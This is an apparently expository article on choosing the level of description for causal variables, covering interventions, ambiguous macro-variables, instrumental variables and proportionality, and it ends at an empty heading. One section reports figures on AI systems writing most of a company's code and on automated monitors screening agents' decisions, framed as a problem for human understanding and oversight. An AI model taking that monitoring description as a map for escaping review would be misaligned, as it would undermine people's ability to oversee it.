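# Choosing the Right Level of Description for Causal Variables in Multi-Level Systems

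## Causal variables, interventions and levels of description

A causal claim connects a change in one feature of a system with a change in another, and most systems offer a choice of features. An engineer can trace a slow web service to one line of its code, to the module that contains the line, or to the amount of memory the service has. A researcher can trace a language model's undesirable behavior to a single training document or to the whole mixture of training data. The level of description, also called the grain, is how finely the chosen variables divide up the states of the system. A causal claim that is true at one level, such as a module, may not be true at another, such as the module's individual lines. Even when a claim is true at both levels, it may be useful at only one. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have all studied how to choose a level, and they share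 a small vocabulary.

### Variables, interventions and models

A causal variable is a feature of a system that can take different values, and changing its value can change something else. A thermostat's setting is a causal variable for room temperature. The colour of the thermostat's casing can also vary, but it does not affect the heating.

An intervention sets a variable from outside without changing the system's other mechanisms. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x. Intervening on a variable differs from observing its value, and confusing the two leads to bad predictions. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. A teacher who observes that a student spent little time on the work can reasonably predict a good grade. But a teacher who orders a struggling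 student to work less, do(hours = 1), should not expect that student's grade to rise, because both hours and grades probably depend on aptitude, which the order does not change. So p(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to be x, can differ from p(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x.

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. The variables on the right of an equation determine the one on the left, and not the reverse. To work out the effect of the intervention do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

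*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. U and V are 1 if the first and second bulbs are lit, D is 1 if there is daylight, and R is 1 if there is light in the room. Otherwise, each is 0. U, V and D are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and R = 1 if at least one of them is 1. Without intervention, the room is dark only when all three are 0, so it has light with probability 7/8. Removing the first bulb is the intervention do(U = 0), which lowers the probability to 3/4. Removing both bulbs lowers it to 1/2, the probability of daylight.

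Someone who walks into the room and finds it dark can conclude for certain that both bulbs are off. But if they make it dark by boarding up the window and throwing a blanket over the bulbs, they have carried out do(R = 0). They can then conclude nothing about the bulbs from the darkness, because the intervention removes the equation for R and leaves those for U and V unchanged.

In the original example, nobody can darken the room that way, because the people in it have no curtains and cannot reach the switch. They can only remove bulbs. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore include a list of allowed interventions in the model: do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. The standard definition allows any variable to be set to any value. The restriction matters for choosing a level of description because a simple model that gives wrong answers about some changes may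 still give right answers about all the changes anyone can make.

### Micro-variables, macro-variables and realizations

When two descriptions of a system differ in detail, the variables in the more detailed one are micro-variables and those in the less detailed one are macro-variables. The values of the micro-variables determine the values of the macro-variables. In the usual example, a litre of gas, the micro-variables are the positions and velocities of about 10²² molecules, and temperature and pressure are macro-variables. Neuroscientists also use macro-variables when they describe the brain by the average activity of a few regions instead of the activity of some 100 billion neurons.

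A realization is a fine-grained state that makes a macro-variable take a given value. A litre of gas at 20 °C has a vast number of realizations because its molecules can share the same energy in different ways. A light bulb that is off also has more than one realization. As Rubenstein and colleagues point out, a person can bring about do(bulb = 0) by flipping the switch or by unscrewing the bulb.

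The relation between micro-variables and macro-variables is not causal, although it is easily mistaken for a causal one. Molecular motion does not cause the temperature of a gas in the way that a flame under the container does. The temperature summarizes the motions, so nobody can change it while holding every molecule's motion fixed. An intervention on a macro-variable is always also an intervention on some of the micro-variables beneath it, even if the person carrying it out does not know which ones.

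### Explanation as knowing what would happen if things were different

The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causal explanation on interventions. On his view, X is a cause of Y, roughly, if some possible intervention on X would change Y in some background circumstances. Explaining why Y happened then means giving information that answers questions about what Y would have been if X had been different. In this sense, a person understands a system to the extent that she can answer such questions correctly, and knowing a true account of what happened counts for little without that ability.

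Understanding of this kind always comes at some level of description, because asking "what if things were different?" requires naming the thing and the difference, and those names fix the level. Lange and Kording describe the same event in two ways. In the first, a vase hits the floor, stress at the point of impact exceeds the toughness of the material, and cracks spread through a network of molecules. In the second, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. The first description lets us answer questions about a tougher glaze or a thicker wall, while the second lets us answer questions about keeping the cat out of the room. A materials scientist who knows everything about fracture but nothing about the cat cannot tell the owner how to save the next vase.

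In principle, a complete micro-level model settles every macro-level answer, provided one also knows which molecular states count as "the cat pushed it". In practice, nobody can measure 10²² molecules, and a person who wants to know only about temperature and pressure would gain nothing from the measurements except the work of adding them up. Lange and Kording make a related point about people, who have limited attention and need to act, so they get by on causal models that are incomplete but good enough.

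Which variables are worth tracking depends on who is asking and what she can change. Once she has picked the variables and specified exactly how she would change them, the effect of that change is a fact about the system, and she can be wrong about it. Lange and Kording go further and treat causality itself as subjective, a matter of how it is useful for an agent to model the world, but choosing a level does not require this view.

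### The usual levels of a software system and of a training run

Engineers already have names for the levels of a software system. The rows below list them from fine to coarse, with examples from an imaginary web service that keeps copies of its results in a cache, a fast store, to avoid computing the same thing twice.

| Level | A causal variable | A change to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | the memory address that one machine instruction reads | patch the instruction to read a different address |
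| Line | the expiry time set in one line of code | change 60 seconds to 300 |
| Function | what the lookup function returns when an entry is missing | return an empty result in place of an error |
| Module | the rule by which the caching module discards entries when full | discard the least used entry instead of the oldest |
| Service | the size of the cache | add two gigabytes |
| Product behaviour | how long a user waits for a page | get the wait under one second |

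Unlike the other changes, the last one can't be made directly. To shorten a user's wait, an engineer has to choose a change from the rows above that has that effect.

A training run, which adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until the network behaves as its developers want, has levels of its own. An episode here is one attempt at a task in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a reward function scores the model's attempts and the model is adjusted to strengthen whatever led to high scores.

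| Level | A causal variable | A change to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight update | the size and direction of one adjustment to the weights | skip that update |
| Example or episode | whether one document is in the training data | take the document out |
| Data source or reward function | the share of the data that is computer code | raise it from 10% to 20% |
| Run settings | the learning rate, which scales every update | halve it |
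| Overall recipe | which stages of training follow one another | add a stage of reinforcement learning |

The order of the rows is a convention, and not every step up a table, from a coarser row to a finer one, goes from a macro-variable to its micro-variables. Some do, since a module consists of functions and the share of code in the data summarizes which documents are there. But a learning rate is an input to each weight update, not something made up of the updates, so it is a cause of them in the ordinary sense.

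Changes near the top of a table do not always have smaller effects than changes near the bottom. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, describes a routine upgrade at the company that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Anthropic's AI model Claude, which tested one environment setting at a time on the running jobs until it isolated the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. Claude then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The whole process took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days. Changing one setting while leaving the others alone is an intervention in the sense given above. The right level for explaining the crash was one flag, and a correct account of the overall recipe would not have helped.

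### How much of the work AI now does

When people wrote every line of a large codebase, nobody knew all of its fine-grained effects, but colleagues could ask whoever wrote a line, who usually had some idea of what it was for. That is becoming less true, and Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this change, nearly all of them self-reported.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a later figure from the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, more than 90% of contributions in September 2026, and more than 45 times as much code per engineer per day in the third quarter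 as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and that no third party has verified the company's internal metrics. Anthropic itself said in June, when the multiple was eight, that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The quantity of code is still what matters here, because a person might need to know the effects of any line.

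Research is moving the same way, from a lower base. According to an index Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic compiled the index from its own work records, such as internal messages, and says that none of the work it measured runs fully autonomously. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, so outsiders cannot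 easily check it.

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that an automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month. A person reading one decision per second without stopping would need over thirty years to read them all. Mint reports that a second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a person. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and quotes an employee describing days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

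According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also states in the stock market filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of frontier models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If understanding means being able to answer what-if questions, the people in charge cannot have it for every line of code and every weight update. They could have it for a coarser set of variables, but much would then depend on which variables are chosen.

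### A service with two caches

A small invented example makes it possible to calculate with these ideas. A web service has two caches, of c1 and c2 gigabytes. The first holds the results that users request most often, so a gigabyte there saves more time. Two equations describe what the caches do:

L = 200 − 4·c1 − c2

B = 3·(c1 + c2)

L is latency, the time the service takes to answer a request, in milliseconds. B is the hourly bill in dollars. The operators set c1 and c2 directly, so within the model nothing causes them. With 10 gigabytes in each cache, L is 150 milliseconds and B is 60 dollars an hour. The intervention do(c1 = 12) takes latency to 142 and the bill to 66, with c2 still at 10. If the hosting company agreed instead to a flat fee of 50 dollars, that would be do(B = 50): the second equation would go, and the caches and the latency would stay as they were. (The first equation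 is only good for modest sizes. At c1 = 50 and c2 = 0 latency reaches zero, which no service manages.)

The operators would like a simpler picture, and they propose to track the total:

M = c1 + c2

M is a macro-variable, and c1 and c2 are its micro-variables. The third equation is a definition rather than a mechanism, so it is impossible to change M while holding both caches fixed. Many pairs of values (c1, c2) realize M = 20, including (10, 10), (20, 0) and (0, 20).

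Suppose a manager sees a weekly report that shows only M, L and B, and decides to raise M from 20 to 24. What should she expect to happen to the bill and to latency? Later questions build on these two: whether M describes the cause with as much detail as makes a difference to each effect (proportionality), whether a model containing only M, L and B is a valid summary of the one containing both caches (causal abstraction), and how large her errors could be if it is not. She might also ask whether a different single number would serve her better than the total, or whether she has to track both caches.

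## Checking that a proposed cause has one definite effect

The manager of the two-cache service wants to raise the total cache size M from 20 to 24 gigabytes. Before she can predict the result, she has to name the outcome she cares about, here latency, and list the changes her engineers could make. Then she can check whether every way of raising M by the same amount has the same effect on latency. If not, M has no single effect on latency, and collecting more data on M will not change that.

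### Ten more gigabytes

A larger change makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The engineers start again with 10 gigabytes in each cache (150 milliseconds, 60 dollars an hour) and add 10 gigabytes to either one, raising M from 20 to 30.

| Where the new memory goes | c1 | c2 | M | Latency (ms) | Bill ($/hour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in cache 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 110 | 90 |
| Half in each | 15 | 15 | 30 | 125 | 90 |
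| All in cache 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 140 | 90 |

The bill, 3·(c1 + c2), rises by 30 dollars in every row because it depends only on the caches' total. Latency falls by 40 milliseconds if all the memory goes into cache 1 but by only 10 if it all goes into cache 2, because a gigabyte in cache 1 reduces latency four times as much as a gigabyte in cache 2.

A macro-level intervention is ambiguous if its effect depends on which realization brings it about. The change do(M = 30) is ambiguous for latency but not for the bill, so whether M is a good causal variable depends on the outcome.

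The range of 10 to 40 milliseconds also rests on the unstated assumption that neither cache shrinks. An engineer who emptied cache 1 and put all 30 gigabytes in cache 2 would also have carried out do(M = 30), but latency would have risen from 150 to 170 milliseconds. So "more cache makes the service faster" can be wrong even about the direction of the effect, unless someone has ruled out that kind of change. The manager's plan to add 4 gigabytes will cost 72 dollars however her engineers do it. Latency will be between 134 and 146 milliseconds if they only add memory, but it could fall outside that range if they also move memory between the caches.

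Variation in how a cause is realized is a problem only if it affects the outcome in question. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives the example of cataract surgery, which different doctors perform at different times of day, in different places and with slightly different equipment. Almost every variable that people use in ordinary life can likewise be realized in many ways.

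### Total cholesterol

The standard example comes from Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Blood carries cholesterol in several forms, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Suppose that LDL causes heart disease, that HDL prevents it, and that researchers who don't know about the two kinds measure only total cholesterol. They find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. But different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so trials of them give different results.

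Spirtes and Scheines present the total cholesterol example as a hypothetical case. Rubenstein and colleagues retell it as history, saying that some experiments found that raising total cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease and others found that it lowered the risk, because some diets had raised LDL and others had raised HDL.

In the hypothetical version, a single answer about the effect of total cholesterol can be badly misleading. Each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one kind is high.

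| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In the imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which gives an overall heart disease rate of about 48%. A doctor who sets a patient's total to medium could cut the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on whether HDL or LDL is the one that is high. She could not use medical records to choose between these figures. Among people whose total is already medium, about 61% have heart disease, because those with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL. That figure is right for predicting who is ill, but neither way of making the total medium would produce it.

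A randomized trial would not expose the problem either. If the researchers use a drug that works by raising HDL, they will find a risk of 10%, and their data will not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given 80%. The trial is sound evidence about the drug, but the researchers would be wrong to report its result as the effect of total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines consider several more honest answers. The researchers could give the whole range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying variables, or say that they can't tell.

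If the researchers assume that every change is unambiguous, they can also draw confident conclusions that are false. In the example, HDL also causes Disease 1, whose probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Spirtes and Scheines work out what researchers could reliably infer from data on total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and one other disease. Under that assumption, the researchers conclude that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. But raising the total by raising HDL makes Disease 1 far more likely. If the researchers allow for ambiguity, their answer becomes "can't tell", which is less informative but true.

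They then alter the table so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on Disease 1 still depends on whether HDL or LDL went up. Total cache size likewise has a definite effect on the bill but not on latency.

The least certain claim here is that HDL protects against heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues took it from the American Heart Association's account of the scientific consensus in 2017. Lower rates of heart disease among people with high HDL would not establish it, just as good grades among students who work few hours do not show that working less improves grades. Showing that HDL is protective would require interventions that raise HDL while leaving LDL and everything else unchanged.

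The example doesn't depend on the claim, however. It requires only that a unit of HDL and a unit of LDL have different effects on the heart. Suppose HDL had no effect. A diet that raised total cholesterol through HDL would then leave the risk of heart disease unchanged, and a diet that raised it through LDL would increase the risk, so total cholesterol would still be an ambiguous cause of heart disease. Studies would disagree about whether it has an effect and how large the effect is, but not about the direction.

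Weichwald and Peters (2020) argue in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* that if a causal model holds in one setting and fails in another, either it leaves out the real causes or its variables have the wrong level of detail. A researcher who has data only on the total can still notice that its effect differs between settings.

### When even the direction is ambiguous

Averages can hide the direction of an effect as well as its size. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) describe a system with four micro-variables in which X1 causes Y1 and, separately, Y2 causes X2. Each effect copies its cause, so Y1 = X1 and X2 = Y2. The macro-variables are the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's.

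Suppose an experimenter can act only on X1 and Y1. When she adds 2 to X1, Y1 also rises by 2, so the X and Y averages both rise by 1. When she adds 2 to Y1, only the Y average changes. She concludes that the X average causes the Y average. Her colleague can act only on X2 and Y2. When he adds 2 to Y2, both averages rise, but when he adds 2 to X2, only the X average does. He concludes that the Y average causes the X average. Both observed the effects correctly, but they reached opposite conclusions because the direction of causation between the averages depends on which actions are available as well as on the system.

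Some variables are ambiguous because of how people define them. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24. An extra hour of exercise has to replace an hour of something else, and losing an hour of sleep may affect health differently from losing an hour of work. "The effect of an extra hour of exercise" is therefore incomplete until someone says what the hour replaces. Every variable that is a share of a fixed total has this problem, including the share of code in a model's training data, whose effect can also depend on what else the data contains.

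### The same condition in epidemiology and economics

Total cholesterol lacks a property that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls treatment variation irrelevance, which means that a person's outcome under a given treatment is the same however the treatment is brought about. If Y(t, k) is the person's outcome when she gets treatment t by method k, the condition is that Y(t, k) = Y(t, k′) for any two methods k and k′. The statistician Donald Rubin had earlier included a similar requirement in his assumptions for estimating causal effects. VanderWeele's condition is stricter than the comparison of probabilities in the cholesterol table because it applies to each individual, and two methods could give the same rate of disease in a population while harming different people.

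*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers use instrumental variables, a common method in economics and epidemiology, without checking that the proposed cause has one definite effect. When an experiment isn't possible, a researcher may look for an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment and is related to the outcome only through that shift. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger famously used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for the effect of education on wages. But a year of education can combine many kinds of learning, which may affect wages differently.

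In the linear model that Tsao and colleagues study, the treatment A is a weighted sum of parts, A = α₁A₁ + … + αₖAₖ. A unit of part j changes the outcome by βⱼ, and a unit of the instrument changes part j by δⱼ. With any amount of data, the standard method converges on

(β₁δ₁ + … + βₖδₖ) / (α₁δ₁ + … + αₖδₖ).

The effect of a policy that raises A by one unit is β₁d₁ + … + βₖdₖ, where dⱼ is how much the policy changes part j.

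Suppose the hosting company offered a discount on memory in some months, chosen at random, and that in those months the operators bought 3 gigabytes for cache 1 for every gigabyte they bought for cache 2. An analyst who sees only M and L and uses the discount as her instrument will estimate that a gigabyte saves (4·3 + 1·1)/(3 + 1) = 3.25 milliseconds. That estimate is right for future purchases in the same proportions, but if the next gigabyte goes into cache 2, it will save only 1 millisecond.

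In general, the estimate is right in two situations. In the first, all the parts have the same effect after adjusting for their weights in the total, so it doesn't matter how a policy changes the total. For schooling, this would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages exactly as much as extra time in high school. In the second, the policy happens to change the parts in the same proportions as the instrument did, which Tsao and colleagues call highly contrived. Otherwise, the estimate matches the policy's effect only if the errors from the different parts happen to cancel, and the two can differ by any amount.

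In one simulation, a policy raises the first part by 2 and lowers the second by 1 for every unit it adds to the total, while the instrument moves both parts equally. When each part has an effect of 2, the estimate and the policy's true effect are both 2. When the first part's effect is −1 and the second's is still 2, the estimate converges on 0.5 but the policy's true effect is −4. A policymaker relying on the estimate would expect a small benefit but cause a large harm.

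A researcher with several instruments can use the Sargan test to check whether they give the same estimate. If the estimates differ, something is wrong. If they agree, the total may still be ambiguous, because two instruments that move the parts in the same proportions will always give the same estimate, even if the parts have different effects. The test also needs strong instruments. Tsao and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations at each setting, and when both instruments were weak, the test had practically no power to detect that the parts had different effects.

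### Splitting the variable or restricting the changes

The manager has two ways to get a definite answer about latency. She can split M into c1 and c2, each of which has a single effect on latency, or keep M and restrict how her engineers may change it.

Splitting gives correct answers about more changes, but someone has to know what the parts are and measure them, which takes work even in the cholesterol case. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) explains that the total also includes a third kind, very low-density lipoprotein (VLDL), which physicians infer from the level of triglycerides, another fat in the blood. They then estimate LDL from this value and the measured total and HDL. So LDL, the variable the split was meant to isolate, is itself calculated partly from the total.

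A proposed cause may also need to be split more than once. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) models the risk of cardiovascular disease with non-HDL cholesterol, which is all cholesterol except HDL, as the variable that a treatment changes. A reduction of 1 millimole per litre multiplies the hazard, the rate at which people develop the disease, by about 0.82, a figure taken from a meta-analysis of LDL trials. Non-HDL cholesterol also includes VLDL, so anyone who applies the figure to every way of lowering non-HDL cholesterol assumes that lowering VLDL reduces risk as much as lowering LDL does.

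A proposed cause needs no finer description once the remaining differences between its realizations don't affect the outcome. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds this into its definition of a macro-variable by grouping micro-states together only if they have the same effect. Someone who sets such a variable to a given value can therefore use any of the corresponding micro-states without changing the effect.

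Restricting the changes is often easier. The manager could require engineers to divide new memory equally between the caches. Each gigabyte of M would then save 2.5 milliseconds, and she could keep using a report that shows only M, L and B. But she would lose the extra 1.5 milliseconds per gigabyte that comes from putting all the memory in cache 1. Her predictions would also depend on everyone following the rule. If a new engineer puts 10 gigabytes in cache 2, the report will show the same M as if he had divided them equally, so her prediction will be wrong and the report won't show why.

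Outside software, people often can't enforce such a rule. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that a city can reduce traffic on a road by imposing a low speed limit, which may send drivers onto other roads, or by providing more public transport, which would not. A planner who has studied only one of these measures knows how reducing traffic that way affects nearby roads, but not what happens when a colleague chooses the other measure.

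Any restriction on which actions count as interventions also has to be set before the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give a dialogue in which Sofia is sure that A causes B and tells Omar what he will see if he intervenes on B. Omar does something that sets B to the right value, but the results don't match her prediction. She replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and sends him back until he gets the result she expected. She may be right, but she could never find out this way that she was wrong. If an action counts as an intervention only when it has the effect the model predicts, every model that fits the passive observations will pass every test. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that four requirements, each reasonable-looking on its own, together lead to this circular rule for any action with a detectable effect.

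The manager could make the same mistake. Suppose she believes that adding a gigabyte of cache saves 4 milliseconds, but an engineer adds a gigabyte to cache 2 and saves only 1 millisecond. If she replies that this was not a proper increase in M, she has protected her belief by changing the meaning of M. If she had written down beforehand that only additions to cache 1 count, the same reply would fairly describe what her model covers. Her note would be a list of allowed interventions, like the one for the room with two light bulbs.

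### Writing down how a change is carried out

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) propose a general requirement that the modeller state how people carry out each high-level intervention at the low level. This is a compromise between splitting the variable and banning some of the changes. Their example is a room thermometer with reading T. Someone could carry out do(T = t) by holding a lighter next to the thermometer, taping the needle in place, or swapping in a digital thermometer that rounds to whole degrees. The requirement is needed because the notation is the same in each case even though different things happen in the room.

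The statement is an intervention kernel, which gives, for each high-level change, the probability of each low-level way of making it. For the caches, the manager might write that when engineers add 10 gigabytes, they put all of it in cache 1 with probability 0.8 and all of it in cache 2 with probability 0.2. The expected saving in latency is then 0.8·40 + 0.2·10 = 34 milliseconds. The kernel gives the question about M and latency a definite answer, although each upgrade saves either 40 or 10 milliseconds. Tsao and colleagues reach the same requirement from statistics, and argue that every causal claim about an aggregate assumes such a distribution, whether or not anyone has written it down.

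Stating the kernel also makes ambiguity a matter of degree. In Rischel and Weichwald's cholesterol example, researchers lose little by replacing LDL and HDL with total cholesterol if they only prescribe diets with comparable effects on both, but lose more if they allow any diet. In a simulation, a program can generate the alternative low-level changes. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) draws high-level changes at random, then draws compatible low-level changes for each. On a live service, an engineer could try a few low-level changes by hand, starting with those she expects to differ most.

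The manager can estimate the probabilities from past records, but Tsao and colleagues warn against simply copying the mixture of parts that appeared with each value of the total, because whatever produced that mixture may also have affected the outcome. Suppose the operators tended to enlarge the caches during quiet months, when the service was fast anyway. In the records, large values of M would go with low latency partly because of the season, and a manager using a kernel that carried over the quiet months along with the cache sizes would attribute the season's effect to M. The kernel should describe how engineers will divide the memory when the manager tells them to add it, whatever the season.

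## Matching the detail of a cause to its effect: proportionality

Splitting total cache size into its two parts gives the manager a cause with one definite effect on latency. Recording the size of each cache together with the serial number of every memory chip in it would also do this, but the serial numbers are unnecessary because replacing a chip with an identical one does not change how long a request takes. Proportionality requires her to describe a cause with as much detail as makes a difference to the effect, and no more.

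The philosopher Ezra Rubenstein (not the Rubenstein of the light-bulb example) discusses a bridge that collapses after a bolt snaps in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* (2024). If the bridge would have survived the bolt failing gradually, because its other parts would have had time to take up the load, then "the bolt snapped" leaves out the suddenness, which mattered. If the bridge would have collapsed either way, the suddenness is unnecessary detail.

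### Red or scarlet

Stephen Yablo introduced the proportionality requirement in 1992, and it is usually illustrated with his example of a pigeon named Sophie. A trainer has taught Sophie to peck at red things of any shade and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks at it. We could say that she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet, and most people prefer the first claim. She would also have pecked at a crimson target, so the exact shade made no difference.

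This preference is hard to turn into a rule that also works in cases where nobody has a strong intuition. Philosophers have proposed four main versions of such a rule, and all four favour red in Sophie's case.

**Screening off.** Yablo's own definition compares a cause with more general and more specific versions of itself. A cause c screens off another cause c* from an effect if the effect would still have happened had c occurred without c*. A cause is proportional if it is both *enough* for the effect, meaning it screens off all its more specific versions, and *required*, meaning none of its more general versions screens it off. Scarlet is not required, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet. "Brightly coloured" is not enough, because she would not have pecked at a bright green target. Red is both enough and required, so it is proportional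 to her pecking.

In the version of proportionality that Michael Strevens defends, a proportional cause is the most general cause that is sufficient for the effect. If a pigeon has been trained to peck at red things, a target's being scarlet is sufficient for pecking, but so is its being red, which is more general. Its being coloured is not sufficient, so the proportional cause is its being red.

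**Covariation.** Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) test a cause without the comparison. They ask whether, across the actual situation and relevant others like it, the effect occurs whenever the cause does and never when the cause is absent. If one of these situations has a crimson target, "scarlet" fails, because Sophie pecks there although the target isn't scarlet. The test has to include situations that didn't actually happen, because otherwise anything that accompanied the pecking would count as sufficient for it.

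**Structural equations.** Woodward's version applies to variables, so it concerns a whole set of alternatives, not just the one that occurred. Ezra Rubenstein's companion article, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* (2024), states it as three conditions on the equation that links cause and effect. The equation is exhaustive if it covers all the relevant situations, accurate if it is right about those it covers, and parsimonious if different values of the cause always give different values of the effect. If every colour counts as relevant, the conditions apply to Sophie as follows.

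| Values of the cause variable | Exhaustive | Accurate | Parsimonious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, not red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet, not scarlet | Yes | No: crimson is not scarlet, but she pecks | Yes |
| Every shade separately | Yes | Yes | No: scarlet and crimson have the same effect |
| Scarlet, cyan | No: a green target is neither | Yes | Yes |

The four versions give different results in odder cases. Suppose someone claims that the red target together with the existence of black holes caused the pecking. Black holes exist in every situation anyone would think relevant, so this combination is present exactly when a red target is. It therefore covaries with pecking just as closely as red does, and its equation is just as good. Yablo's version handles this case better because it compares the combination directly with the plain red target, which shows that the black holes are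 unnecessary.

But Yablo's version has trouble with a coin that makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. The coin's size and shape produce the sound, and its monetary value does not, even though a coin of a different value would have sounded different because mints make coins of different values in different sizes. Value is neither a more general nor a more specific version of size and shape, so Yablo's comparison does not apply. Ezra Rubenstein thinks Strevens's version can best handle the coin, if someone can explain the sense in which size and shape are sufficient for the sound and value is not.

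The coin problem can arise when an engineer analyzes server logs. If a team always deploys its large servers in one region, the region's name will predict speed as reliably as the servers' size does, until somebody puts a small server there. None of the four tests replaces the intervention of moving a server and measuring its speed.

### Truth, explanation or usefulness

Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with saying that the scarlet colour caused the pecking. List and Menzies, like Strevens, hold that the claim is false because causes have to be proportional to their effects. Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, attribute this view to Yablo too. Ezra Rubenstein calls the attribution a mistake, citing Yablo's remark that proportionality is a reason for preferring one candidate over another, not a necessary condition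 of causation.

The truth reading, on which a causal claim is true only if the cause is proportional to its effect, rules out some plainly true claims. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. The window breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so her throw does not covary with the breakage and is not proportional to it on List and Menzies's version, even though she plainly broke the window. Systems with backups have this structure by design. If a power cut takes down a server, an engineer should be able to say so even if a second fault would have taken it down a minute later.

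Others, including Woodward and Bradley Weslake, hold that both claims about Sophie are true but that the one about red explains more. Scarlet counts as a cause on Woodward's account because some intervention on it, such as showing a blue target instead, would have stopped the pecking. In *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward (2021) adds that a claim can satisfy proportionality to a greater or lesser degree. This is more plausible than a strict condition, because almost no everyday cause guarantees its effect. For example, a stray particle could hit Sophie hard enough to kill her as a red target is presented, but few would conclude that red therefore fails to be proportional to the pecking.

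On the third reading, the only thing wrong with the claim is what listeners will infer from it. Thomas Bontly (2005) relies on the conversational rule that speakers should give as much information as the occasion calls for and no more. If someone mentions that the target was scarlet, listeners assume that the shade mattered. Cei Maslen (2017) objects that the scarlet claim is not obviously more informative than the red one. If causes are sufficient for their effects, "red caused it" conveys that any shade of red would have been enough, which "scarlet caused it" does not. She proposes instead that the scarlet claim misleads by suggesting the wrong contrast, that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet rather than some other red.

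The explanatory reading of proportionality matters most to someone who wants to change a system. Suppose a trainer believes only that scarlet targets cause Sophie the pigeon to peck. Her belief is true, and she will correctly predict pecking whenever she shows a scarlet target. But if she tries to stop the pecking by hiding the scarlet targets and leaves the crimson ones out, Sophie will keep pecking, because she pecks at any red target.

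### Mental causes and physical ones

Yablo's 1992 paper was about the mind, and the best-known use of proportionality is against the causal exclusion argument. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for something and does so. Some pattern of firing neurons realizes the intention, and that pattern seems to be enough to move the arm. If the intention is distinct from the pattern, it seems not to cause the movement, unless the movement has two separate and complete causes.

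A defender of the truth reading can reply that the intention, not the firing pattern, caused the monkey to reach. The monkey could have had the same intention with slightly different neurons firing, and it would still have reached. The exact pattern is therefore too specific, as scarlet is, while the intention is proportional to the effect. The two do not compete because only the intention qualifies as a cause.

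Someone who finds the exclusion argument convincing can restate it without the word "cause". The firing pattern was physically sufficient for the movement whether or not its details made a difference, so they can still ask what the intention added. Ezra Rubenstein points out that anyone defending the intention's role now needs a separate argument that a sufficient physical state does not make the mental one irrelevant. Proportionality might contribute to that argument, but it is not enough by itself. On the explanatory reading, it does even less to exclude the physical cause, since claims about the firing pattern and the intention can both be true.

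### Scarlet against cyan

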